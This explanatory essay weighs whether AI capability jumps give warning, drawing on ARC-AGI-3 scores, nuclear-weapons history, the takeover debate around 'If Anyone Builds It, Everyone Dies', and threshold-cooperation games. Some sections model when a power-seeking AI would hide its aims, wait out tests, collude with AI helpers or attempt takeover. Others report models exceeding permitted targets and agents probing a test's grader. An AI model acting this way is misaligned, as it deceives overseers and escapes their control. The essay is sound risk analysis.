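When the foundation released the test in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50% under the scoring method in the paper's April revision. Later, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for that model, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

The test conditions changed slightly between models. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new standard prompt that invites models to carry information from one move to the next. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost about $40,000. In July, it had time to test Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort, so more testing might have found a higher score.

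A much larger effect came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what information it keeps between moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning and summarise the history when it gets long. Astra scored 99.9% in that harness, and the run cost about $7,000 less. It still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none.

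OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol played surprisingly badly. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so Sol had to keep working out the game again. Two settings that OpenAI already used in its products raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, a difference of 92 points, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had made the same comparison. In the standard harness the difference is 55 points, so the other 37 come from the change of harness. TNW adds that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level. Much of the ability that seemed to arrive in September may therefore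 have been present in July, in a model that lacked a good memory.

The standard harness compares models from different companies more fairly. The higher score may be more relevant for estimating danger, because an attacker has no reason to run the model without its memory.

Measured in years of earlier progress, Astra's result is a small jump. From March to 24 July, the best score rose by about 7.4 points a month. Astra added 32.5 points in six weeks, which would have taken a little over four months at that pace, so it was about three months ahead of the trend. On a logarithmic axis, however, it was behind the trend. The best score had grown sixtyfold in four months, and six more weeks at that rate would have quadrupled it to an impossible 120%, but Astra only doubled it. It's unclear which trend to extend from four months of data on a scale that stops at 100%.

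The rise over the six months looks more like a jump than Astra's part of it does. Older models would presumably have scored close to zero, so after years without visible progress on such games, scores rose to 62.7% between spring and autumn.

The much broader Epoch index shows nothing similar. It rises 14 points a year, so it gains six or seven points in that time. Astra scored 61 points on a second broad index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, according to TNW. Astra gave fewer made-up answers than its predecessor but did worse on a test of economically valuable tasks.

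ARC Prize nevertheless sees "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" in Astra. The two views are compatible if the change was large but limited to some kinds of task. A 55-point gain on one test raises a plain average of 40 tests by only about 1.4 points.

### Did the jump make AI more dangerous?

A model can be dangerous without being good at these puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 but completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

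Astra is dangerous because of its hacking skills, which OpenAI rates as Critical. On the hacking test ExploitGym, Willison lists 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol, a gain of 12 points, while the puzzle score rose by 55. Published results on another test, ExploitBench, are hard to use because they conflict. Willison lists 78.5% for Sol, while TNW describes versions of OpenAI's launch post that listed 5.5% and later 11.5%.

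The risk of a model going beyond its permitted targets may even have fallen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on difficult or impossible tasks and without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, Sol did this in 48% of cases and Astra in none. However, this is OpenAI's own test, and AISI saw Astra attempt simulated supply-chain attacks.

A jump on a harmless test can still be a useful sign of other skills. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can carry out serious cyberattacks. Suppose also that 60% of models with that ability make a leap on puzzles, and 20% of models without it do. If the new model makes such a leap, the chance that it can carry out the attacks is

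(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 43%

The researcher's estimate has doubled, but the model is just as dangerous as it was before the puzzle test. The sensible response is to test its hacking skills directly.

Nobody knows the real percentages. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games make the same demands as real tasks: novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. This supports a link between puzzle scores and danger, since an intruder in an unfamiliar computer network also has to explore, work out how things are connected and plan a route. But ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and GPT-5.5's results show that a low puzzle score is no evidence of safety.

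The puzzle score can also no longer measure progress among the best models. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, so its successors cannot score higher even if they are more dangerous. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites OpenAI results that put the model 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that it is also the first model OpenAI has released that the company rates "High" for AI self-improvement.

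The jump also contradicted ARC Prize's forecast that AI would keep needing more moves than people even after it learned to finish the games. Within six months Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, used fewer moves than the typical human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. AISI was similarly wrong when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve "Zero Energy". If even the people who designed a test can be this wrong about it, estimates of when AI will reach a danger threshold should probably cover a wider range of dates.

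This evidence should carry less weight, though, because jumps will be more common on ARC Prize's tests than among AI skills in general. ARC Prize builds its tests around tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, so scores start near zero and rise sharply as soon as AI acquires the missing skill.

### The atomic bomb

Explosive power is much more directly connected to harm than a puzzle score is. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of each. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from roughly half a kilogram to two. For Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki, it was about 4,500. At the earlier rate of progress, that increase would have taken around 7,000 years. It would still have taken more than 3,000 if the earlier trend is drawn as a straight line or without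 the first data on gunpowder.

The study is part of a survey of 38 technological trends, in which ten advances each equalled more than a century of earlier progress. Most of them threatened nobody. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. Even a large advance in a weapon could have little effect. The Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile, but the shells were small and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

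The survey also found 4.6 jumps per trend for single features of a product, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, compared with 0.7 for other measures. The researchers picked many of the trends because they expected to find jumps, so both rates are too high for technology in general. The difference is still relevant to risk because harm usually depends on several features at once, and a leap in one may achieve little while the others lag behind.

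Cost figures for early atomic bombs show no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar. Producing one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 prices, and the average cost, including development, was about $111,000 per ton. TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. AI Impacts considers these figures weak, partly because they include the whole nuclear weapon but only the explosive in a conventional one.

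The number of people that one air raid could kill did not jump comparably either. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, about 280 American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August killed about 140,000 by the end of the year, according to the most common estimate. The death toll of the worst raid had risen by less than half, even though explosive power per kilogram had risen more than two-thousandfold.

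The atomic bomb immediately reduced the effort needed to kill the same number of people. A single aircraft carried the Hiroshima bomb, and American analysts estimated after the war that 220 bombers with ordinary bombs could have done the same damage. An enemy with working air defences could expect to limit the destruction by shooting down some of the 220 bombers, but it would have to stop every atomic bomb to prevent destruction on that scale.

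In 1945 and 1946, the small number of bombs limited the damage nuclear weapons could do. AI Impacts cites a count of nine built by the end of the 1946 tests, five of which had exploded. The remaining four could have destroyed several more cities, but not a large country, let alone a civilisation. The arsenals then grew quickly for two decades. The American numbers below come from official records, and the Soviet numbers come from later Western estimates.

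| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | about 300 | about 5 |
| 1955 | about 2,400 | about 200 |
| 1960 | about 18,600 | about 1,600 |
| 1965 | about 31,000 | about 6,000 |

Individual weapons became more powerful as well. A bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961 released about 50 megatons, nearly 280 times as much as the first nine American bombs combined. The first intercontinental missiles cut the time for an attack between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes, and no defence could reliably stop them. The risk to whole civilisations thus grew steeply but in many stages over some twenty years, as governments added more warheads, hydrogen bombs and missiles to an invention from 1945.

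### The case for dating the danger to 1945

Some people think this account explains the jump away. In a discussion under *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one commenter objects to researchers choosing the time window and the measure to fit a pattern, and gives explosive power per dollar as an example. The objection is a strong one, because no government in 1945 was mainly interested in whether its explosives had become cheaper. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the first atomic test, with no earlier period of weaker atomic bombs that could have alerted people there to the danger.

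Whether danger jumped in 1945 also depends on whether risk means the danger in a given year or over the whole future. In an invented example, the yearly chance of a nuclear war that destroys civilisation is zero through 1949, rises by 0.1 percentage points each year from 1950, and stays at 1% from 1959. The yearly risk never jumps, but the chance of at least one such war between 1946 and 1995 is about 34%. Someone who gave the bomb even odds of ever working would have put the chance of such a war in that period at about 17% before the first test and 34% the day after it succeeded.

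On this view, the decisive event was the proof that the bomb worked. After that, the United States needed factories more than discoveries to build thousands of bombs, and every other government knew that such a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union tested its own four years later.

However, the arsenals of the 1960s did not follow automatically from the test. The United States had only about 50 warheads in 1948, and governments discussed international control of atomic energy from 1946. If they had agreed, the same invention would have led to a much lower risk. Cities were clearly in danger from 1945. A danger to civilisation also became possible that year, but its size depended on decisions governments made over the next twenty years.

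### How far the comparison goes

The bomb and the puzzle scores both jumped on a narrow measure while a broader one hardly moved. The broader measure was explosive power per dollar for the bomb and the Epoch index for the puzzles. But explosive power contributes directly to deaths, so an increase was bound to matter once there were enough bombs. Solving puzzles does no damage itself, and the scores' relevance to danger depends on an uncertain link with other skills.

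The leaps also have different causes. AI Impacts thinks the bomb's suddenness came mainly from the enormous gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei, not from the chain reaction, which people often credit. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that scientists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first explosion. Even if bombs had grown gradually stronger over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts sees no obvious equivalent in AI. The puzzle scores passed through several values on the way up, and OpenAI's experiments with memory explain part of the rise.

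The comparison with nuclear weapons is least reassuring about how long a jump takes to have its full effect. Nuclear arsenals took twenty years to build because each warhead needed scarce material and a great deal of industrial work. Software is easy to copy, so a model much better at hacking than earlier ones could be running in thousands of places soon after its release.

In reply to a similar argument, AI Impacts has said that copying can't create a jump by itself. A new program normally replaces one that is only slightly worse and already has many users, so spreading it quickly changes little. But AI Impacts accepts that copying may amplify a jump that has already happened. For a model with a dangerous new skill, the delay would then depend mostly on who the developer gives access to and how well the safeguards work.

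## The dispute over whether gradual progress gives warning of a takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against people's wishes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this will happen if anyone uses today's methods to build a superintelligence, an AI much better than people at almost every mental task. Many critics reply that AI improves gradually, so people will have time to notice the danger and deal with it.

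The book includes a story about an AI called Sable. Its developer, Galvanic, finds a way to run Sable on many chips in parallel and suddenly does so on a massive scale, and Sable starts to plot against the company. According to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's notes on its video version, Sable works on a large set of mathematics problems and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Later in the story, there is a global pandemic in several waves.

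The philosopher William MacAskill objects that sudden, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, an online discussion of the book's critics, quotes his review ("foom" is slang for an AI's explosive self-improvement). He accepts that AI might go from automating AI research to superintelligence within months or years, but not within the "days or seconds" that Yudkowsky once considered. He mainly complains that the book moves straight from current models to a strong superintelligence. He expects a period in between when people can use huge amounts of AI labour to make the next models safe, and can learn what the first superintelligent systems will be like.

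*Why do I think the story involves a lot of discontinuity*, an online comment, lists the places where Sable's story departs from gradual progress. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, when modest theorems still impress Galvanic's engineers. The company makes no serious effort to measure what Sable can do. Sable's parallel method works very well in its first version. No rival AI does anything important. The commenter thinks smoother progress would be substantially less risky, though not necessarily safe.

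Defenders of the book answer that Sable's story is slow, because the AI's abilities stall for a long time at about the human level. Both descriptions seem fair, since the abilities leap once at the start and then plateau. Buck Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (the book's initials), thinks a real company would probably add chips step by step for practical reasons. But he expects the company to be so careless that things would probably still go badly.

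### How fast "sometimes" becomes "reliably"

Defenders also say that critics track how intelligent an AI is when they should track whether it can outwit humanity. Its intelligence may rise slowly, but it can go from sometimes outwitting people to reliably outwitting them in a short time. Its success rate would follow the same S-shaped curve as in the made-up cyberattack example.

Chess is a popular illustration because players have numerical ratings. In one version of the argument, chess programs gained about 50 points a year for 40 years. A grandmaster in 2000 could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%.

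These numbers don't fit together. Under the Elo system, which produces the ratings, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A score of 90% requires a lead of about 382 points, and a player who scores 10% is 382 points behind. The computer therefore has to gain about 763 points, which takes 15 years at 50 points a year. After ten years the grandmaster would still score 34%.

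The 2007 jump in chess ratings may explain the difference, since it would add five years' worth of progress to the decade, for a total of about fifteen. But if the jump is why the grandmaster's results changed so quickly, chess is a weaker example of steady progress causing a sudden change.

The general rule is

length of the transition = width of the transition / speed of progress

An AI that gains one IQ point a day would go from posing a low risk of takeover to posing a high one in a month if that transition spans 30 points, but in ten months if it spans 300. Nobody has measured how many points it spans, so steady progress alone doesn't show whether the danger would arrive suddenly.

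Whether a change is sudden also depends on how long people need to respond to it. Defenders point out that 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, after more than two centuries of gradual improvement in engines. The decline looks abrupt on a chart of the whole period, but farmers had 20 years to adjust. The same defenders say AI went from somewhat useful to transforming software development in about nine months of 2025. That is more an impression than a measurement, but if a takeover threat developed as quickly, governments might not agree on a response in time.

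The transition could be narrower than the chess example suggests if the outcome depends on many separate contests. Suppose two players play a 101-game match with no draws. Luck mostly averages out over that many games, so a slightly better player usually wins. A player needs to gain only about 88 points to go from a 10% chance of winning the match to a 90% chance, which takes less than two years at 50 points a year.

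A past prediction that proved wrong gives some reason to expect a wider range. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Collier recalls that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the intellect of a village idiot and that of Einstein. AI has spent plenty of time there, but that may not be the range that matters for a takeover.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their expectation of thresholds partly on evolution. Human brains grew gradually to three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet only humans have been to the moon. In a dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth functions, and that people imagine AI as one smooth function only because they don't know its story yet. This is a good reason to take thresholds seriously, but it doesn't show where they are. The website for If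 Anyone Builds It also concedes that language and science may not be critical thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the beginning.

A takeover would probably require several abilities, such as escaping from a company's computers, persuading people, designing viruses and doing AI research. If these abilities arrive at different times, researchers can study the early ones while the AI still lacks the others. But the early ones keep improving, so if the last ability arrives three years after the others, the AI has had three more years to get better at persuasion.

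The last missing piece may be long-term memory and constant running. One participant in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* suggests that a language model with both could start pursuing goals overnight without getting any smarter. The puzzle results give this idea a little support, because GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it could keep its reasoning and history.

### An attempt that nobody can rehearse

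Yudkowsky and Soares would expect disaster even if the transition took years. Their defenders explain why with the example of a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but eventually it is large enough for a coup to succeed. Everything the government knows about the general's loyalty comes from before that point. During that time, a disloyal general who knew a coup would fail would have behaved like a loyal one.

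The argument about AI has the same structure:

1. Developers can study systems that are too weak to take over, but they need to know how a system behaves when it is strong enough.
2. A system that wants power and knows it would lose has a reason to behave well until it can win.
3. If the first system that can win decides to try, people lose control and can't correct their mistake.

None of these steps depends on how fast AI improves. Developers could stage a fake opportunity for a takeover, but a very capable AI might recognise it as a test.

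In a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler compares the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the conditions before the craft enters the atmosphere, and the Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than $100 million, seems to have been lost to something they did not foresee. But they could build another spacecraft afterwards, and the Martian atmosphere was not trying to deceive them.

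How much we can learn from a clean test record depends on how well a dangerous AI hides. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model would seize power if it could. If such a model never gave itself away, a thousand clean tests would leave the estimate at 50%. If it gave itself away in 1% of tests, 300 clean tests would cut the estimate to about 5%. The first-attempt argument is therefore strongest when a dangerous AI hides almost perfectly.

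MacAskill disagrees with the conclusion that a gradual build-up has little or no value. He quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who agrees that people have to get alignment, which means giving an AI goals that fit human wishes, right on the first critical try. But Christiano thinks they can learn something about it from earlier experiments and failures.

Shlegeris makes a similar distinction. He has a good deal of sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he rejects the further claim that nothing in the years before superintelligence will change the outcome, because he expects researchers to have far more experience by then with AIs that do harmful things nobody intended.

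MacAskill pictures people learning to control an AI slightly below the human level, using it to help control one at the human level, and continuing from there. Whether this is safer than one big leap depends on the risk of each step. Suppose the leap has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Ten smaller steps are just as dangerous in total if each has a 6.7% chance of disaster. If each has a 1% chance, the total risk is under 10%.

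Critics of the book expect small steps to be much safer, because each one brings experience and better helpers. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a flaw could stay hidden through the first nine steps and cause disaster at the tenth, so success at the earlier steps would be weak evidence that the last one is safe.

Participants in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* draw opposite lessons from other kinds of engineering. One argues that nobody expects to "solve" car safety permanently, because engineers keep improving it and it only has to be good enough. Another replies with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because cold rubber seals failed to hold back hot gas, and such seals either hold or fail. The comparison with cars seems right for AI failures that people survive and can learn from, but after a takeover nobody would be in a position to design a better version.

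### Would a dangerous AI wait?

The first-attempt argument depends on the assumption that a power-seeking AI can wait before acting. Many critics expect weaker systems to try too early and fail visibly. Collier notes that even supporters of *AI 2027*, a fairly extreme scenario, expect several competing AIs to become more capable and more power-seeking over years, which gives people many chances to catch them.

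Waiting also has a cost for the AI, because its developer may replace it. Suppose the AI can make only one attempt and cares only about success. Its chance of success p follows an S-shaped curve and takes T months to rise from 10% to 90%. In any month the developer is equally likely to replace the AI, and does so after L months on average. The AI does best to wait as long as its chance of success grows faster, in percentage terms, than the risk of replacement cuts into its prospects. That leads it to act when

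p = 1 − T / (4.39 × L)

If the formula gives zero or less, the AI should act at once, however poor its chances.

| Time for the chance of success to rise from 10% to 90% | Chance of success when the AI acts, if replaced after 6 months on average | Same, if replaced after 12 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 85% | 92% |
| 12 months | 54% | 77% |
| 24 months | 9% | 54% |

The first takeover attempt will probably succeed if the transition is fast, but it fails about nine times in ten if the transition takes 24 months and replacement is frequent. So a slow transition can produce warnings even if the AI plans carefully, which supports MacAskill's view that speed matters. Steady progress in capability doesn't guarantee a slow transition, though, because the transition may span only a small range of capability.

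The model may also overstate how likely the AI is to be impatient. An AI that expects its successor to share its goals loses little when the developer replaces it, so it can keep waiting. But an AI that overestimates its chances would attempt a takeover too early, giving a warning that the formula doesn't predict.

A failed takeover attempt could still kill many people. Shlegeris adds that a takeover by an AI barely strong enough to succeed may kill more people than one by a vastly superior AI, because the weaker AI might have to kill people to win even if it would prefer not to. So the harm from a successful takeover could fall as capability rises, while the chance of success goes up.

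The agents in the 2026 incidents left so many traces that they seem careless rather than patient. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand a test's grader, so their carelessness is weak evidence about how an AI that aims to take over would behave. The record would also omit any system that was successfully hiding such an aim.

Defenders can improve as well, as in the cyberattack example. If the human chess players gained 30 points a year against the computer's 50, the transition would take 38 years instead of 15. But if the defenders rely on AI helpers that also secretly seek power, the helpers might join the takeover. Some participants in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* consider this a serious possibility, while another argues that several AIs are less likely to scheme together than a single AI is to scheme alone.

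### What people would do with a warning

Even a clear warning helps only if people act on it. OpenAI's staff, for example, let the hacking test continue after the alert in June 2026. Yudkowsky has long been pessimistic about how people would respond. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls a post from 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard".

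The usefulness of a warning also depends on how much safety work remains. A two-year delay may be enough if developers already know the right precautions and have just skipped them, but it may achieve very little if making AI safe requires a completely different way of building it. In that case, a warning would help mainly if it led governments to halt AI development for much longer.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster at any speed of progress, so the website for *If Anyone Builds It* treats possible thresholds mainly as a reason to act early. It points out that our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to travel the rest of the way. Anyone who had waited for the halfway point before paying attention would have had almost no time left.

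Collier reports that Yudkowsky said, in response to an earlier version of her review, that his arguments don't depend on fast progress. She disagrees, because without some radical break she finds it hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. A reviewer in *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares have adopted a broader picture of AI progress but still reason as if it will be sudden.

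The authors are right that a takeover doesn't require a leap in capability. But without one, their near-certainty of disaster is harder to defend, because they have to show more than that an AI could hide its aims and win. Suppose disaster requires that a power-seeking AI hides successfully, that experience with weaker systems teaches people too little, and that people fail to act on any warnings. If each of these has a 90% chance, given that the ones before it hold, the chance of all three is about 73%. That would be a terrifying risk, but well short of certainty. Other routes to disaster could raise the total.

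### Many small harms instead of a takeover

A catastrophe could also happen without any single AI becoming strong enough to defeat humanity. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes it to collapse.

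These disruptions could include false news, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation. People usually class them as social or ethical problems, separate from existential risks. Kasirzadeh argues that the disruptions can interact. A society that no longer trusts its news or its government, for example, may cope badly with a financial crisis, and the crisis may then weaken the government further. The final shock can be modest if the institutions that used to absorb such shocks have become fragile.

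In this case too, risk can rise steeply while its cause changes steadily. Suppose society faces one major shock a year and collapses if the size of the shock exceeds its resilience R. If the sizes average 10 points and follow an exponential distribution, in which large shocks are much rarer than small ones, the yearly chance of collapse is

P = e^(−R/10)

Resilience starts at 100 points, and AI-related harms reduce it by 5 points a year. Although this decline is steady, the yearly chance of collapse grows by about 65% each year, from about one in 22,000 at first to 0.7% after ten years and 8% after fifteen.

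This scenario would produce plenty of warnings, but each would look like an ordinary problem. Tests of the most capable model could miss the danger completely, because the danger comes from the combined effects of many systems and from the condition of society. Repairing society's resilience would help at any stage. If people restored 5 points of resilience a year, the chance of collapse would stop rising even if AI kept doing the same amount of harm.

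The paper makes a conceptual case and doesn't estimate how quickly AI is weakening society. Societies also adapt to new technologies, and some uses of AI may make them more resilient. Without evidence on the size of these opposing effects, we can't tell whether society's resilience is falling.

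## Laboratory games on avoiding a catastrophic threshold

Even a clear warning may not stop an AI developer that expects its rivals to carry on. Economists have studied a similar problem in games that students play with poker chips and small sums of money. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had climate change in mind, where countries must cut emissions enough to avoid a tipping point that nobody can locate exactly. The instructions to the students never mentioned the climate, so the results may also apply to other dangers with a threshold.

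### A game with cheap and costly chips

In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for a common pool and could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten costly ones at €1.00 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to every member of the group. The students kept whatever they didn't spend, and each received a separate €20 so that nobody could end up in debt.

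A cheap chip costs its buyer 10 cents and pays the group 50 cents, of which the buyer gets only 5. The group therefore does best if all players buy all ten of their cheap chips, but each player does best by buying none. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated. A costly chip also pays the group 50 cents, which is less than it costs, so these payments alone give the group no reason to buy one.

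Two other versions of the game added a catastrophe. If the pool held fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. In one version the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the other they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number after they had paid. A group had at most 100 cheap chips, so it needed costly chips to be safe.

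Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution. Everyone could see these announcements, but they were not binding. The students played five practice rounds in changing groups and then one round for money. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold | Average number of chips in the pool | Groups that reduced the danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | (no catastrophe possible) |
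| Between 100 and 200 | 77 | 1 of 10, which cut the chance of catastrophe by 7% |
| Known to be 150 | 151 | 8 of 10, which avoided catastrophe completely |

The known threshold changed what a selfish player should do. Suppose a group is on course for exactly 150 chips. A player who holds back one costly chip saves €1.00 but gives up a 5-cent payment and loses €15. Each player therefore wants to cooperate as long as the others do, which game theorists call a coordination game. It is also stable for everyone to buy nothing, because a single player can buy only 20 chips and can't reach 150 alone. But each player ends up with €12.50 if everyone buys 15 chips and loses €4 if nobody buys any, so a group that can talk has an obvious plan to agree on.

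When the threshold was uncertain, people on average proposed a target of 166 chips and pledged about 16 each, but bought fewer than 8. Only 18% bought at least as many as they had pledged, compared with 98% when they knew the threshold. The prospect of catastrophe raised the average pool from 49 chips to 77, but preventing the catastrophe required at least 100.

Players still cooperated when only the size of the loss was uncertain. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg kept the threshold at 150 but used the wheel to set a loss between €10 and €20. All ten groups avoided catastrophe. This makes sense, since even the smallest possible loss was far more than a player could save by withholding a costly chip. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, three groups in ten reduced the chance of catastrophe, and the best of them still faced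 an 80% chance. Rivals may therefore be able to agree without knowing how bad a catastrophe would be, but they have more trouble if they don't know the threshold that triggers it.

### When a costly chip pays for itself

How much uncertainty can a group tolerate? Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between Qmin and Qmax, and the pool is already somewhere in that range. A player is deciding whether to buy one more costly chip. It costs c and pays the player b. It also lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 / (Qmax − Qmin). If a catastrophe would cost the player X, the chip lowers the player's expected loss by X / (Qmax − Qmin), so it is worth buying if

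b + X / (Qmax − Qmin) ≥ c

which rearranges to

X ≥ (c − b) × (Qmax − Qmin)

In the game, the net cost of a costly chip, c − b, is €0.95, and X is €15, so the condition holds if the range is no wider than 15 / 0.95 = 15.8 chips.

Outside that limit, the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma. When the range runs from 100 to 200, a costly chip priced at €1.00 lowers each player's expected loss by €0.15 and pays each player €0.05. It is therefore worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2.00 to the group of ten. Each player loses money by buying one, even though the group would do best if everyone bought.

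The condition compares one chip with the next, so it isn't enough on its own for very narrow ranges. A player also has to prefer paying a full share to paying nothing. With the threshold at 150, buying nothing saves €6.00 and gives up €0.75 in payments, so the loss has to be at least €5.25, and €15 is well above that.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the predicted limit in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by adding three more ranges, all centred on 150.

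| Possible thresholds | Cut in a player's expected loss from one costly chip | Average pool | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 154 | 4 certainly, 6 with a chance of 30% to 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 117 | none |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 113 | none |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 77 | 1 with a chance of 7% |

Cooperation failed between the first and second rows, where the benefit of a chip drops below its net cost of €0.95. Widening the range by only five chips at each end cut the average pool by 36 chips. The largest pool in the second row was 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold.

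The players' expectations of one another probably explain why the failure was so complete. A costly chip reduces the danger only if the pool has reached the bottom of the range. A player who expects the others to buy 110 chips in total can't get the pool to 140, so even a generous player has little reason to buy costly chips.

The theory predicted where cooperation would fail better than it predicted how much people would give. Purely selfish players should have bought nothing in the last three rows, but the students bought many chips, partly because the cheap ones cost so little. In the first row, selfish players could have supported a pool of 155, but six groups contributed less than that and left themselves some risk. The experiment had only ten groups for each range and tested no width between 10 and 20 chips, so the limit could be well above or below 15.8.

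### A sharp threshold in an unknown place

In all these games the threshold is perfectly sharp, since a single chip can decide whether everyone loses €15. But players who don't know where it is face a slope. If the pool holds Q chips, each player's expected loss is

L(Q) = X × (Qmax − Q) / (Qmax − Qmin)

for any Q within the range. This is a ramp, a straight line from €15 at the bottom of the range to zero at the top.

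If a game had no threshold and each chip from the 141st to the 160th lowered the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, players would face the same odds at every pool size as those who know that a sharp threshold lies somewhere between 140 and 160. A rational player would treat the two games alike, so the results for uncertain thresholds are also evidence about gradual risks. Real people, however, might respond differently to a danger described as gradual.

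So the incentive to cooperate depends on how steeply expected loss changes with each player's contribution. A discontinuity is neither necessary nor sufficient. Most players kept their word when the change was spread over ten chips, which was still steep enough, but a sudden threshold that could be anywhere between 140 and 160 gave players too little reason to cooperate.

Real risk curves are more likely to be S-shaped than straight. On an S-shaped curve, a chip reduces the risk most in the middle and very little near the ends, so selfish players stop before they are completely safe. As an invented example, suppose the chance of catastrophe follows such a curve centred on 150 chips, with the prices and the €15 loss unchanged. The table gives the risk that remains when another costly chip would no longer pay for itself.

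| Number of chips over which the risk falls from 90% to 10% | Risk that remains |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6% |
| 8 | 13% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 16 | 36% |
| 18 | nearly 100% |

The curves in the last two rows would look almost the same on a chart. But on the last curve, every chip lowers a player's expected loss by less than €0.95, so cooperation never starts. In every row, the players would be better off reducing the risk below 2% if they could make a binding agreement.

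A larger loss has the same effect as a narrower range. If the catastrophe cost each player €95 instead of €15, a costly chip would pay for itself even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. This is a reason for some optimism about AI, where a developer would lose everything it has in the worst outcomes. But restraint could be very expensive too, and the condition depends on the ratio of the loss to the cost of restraint.

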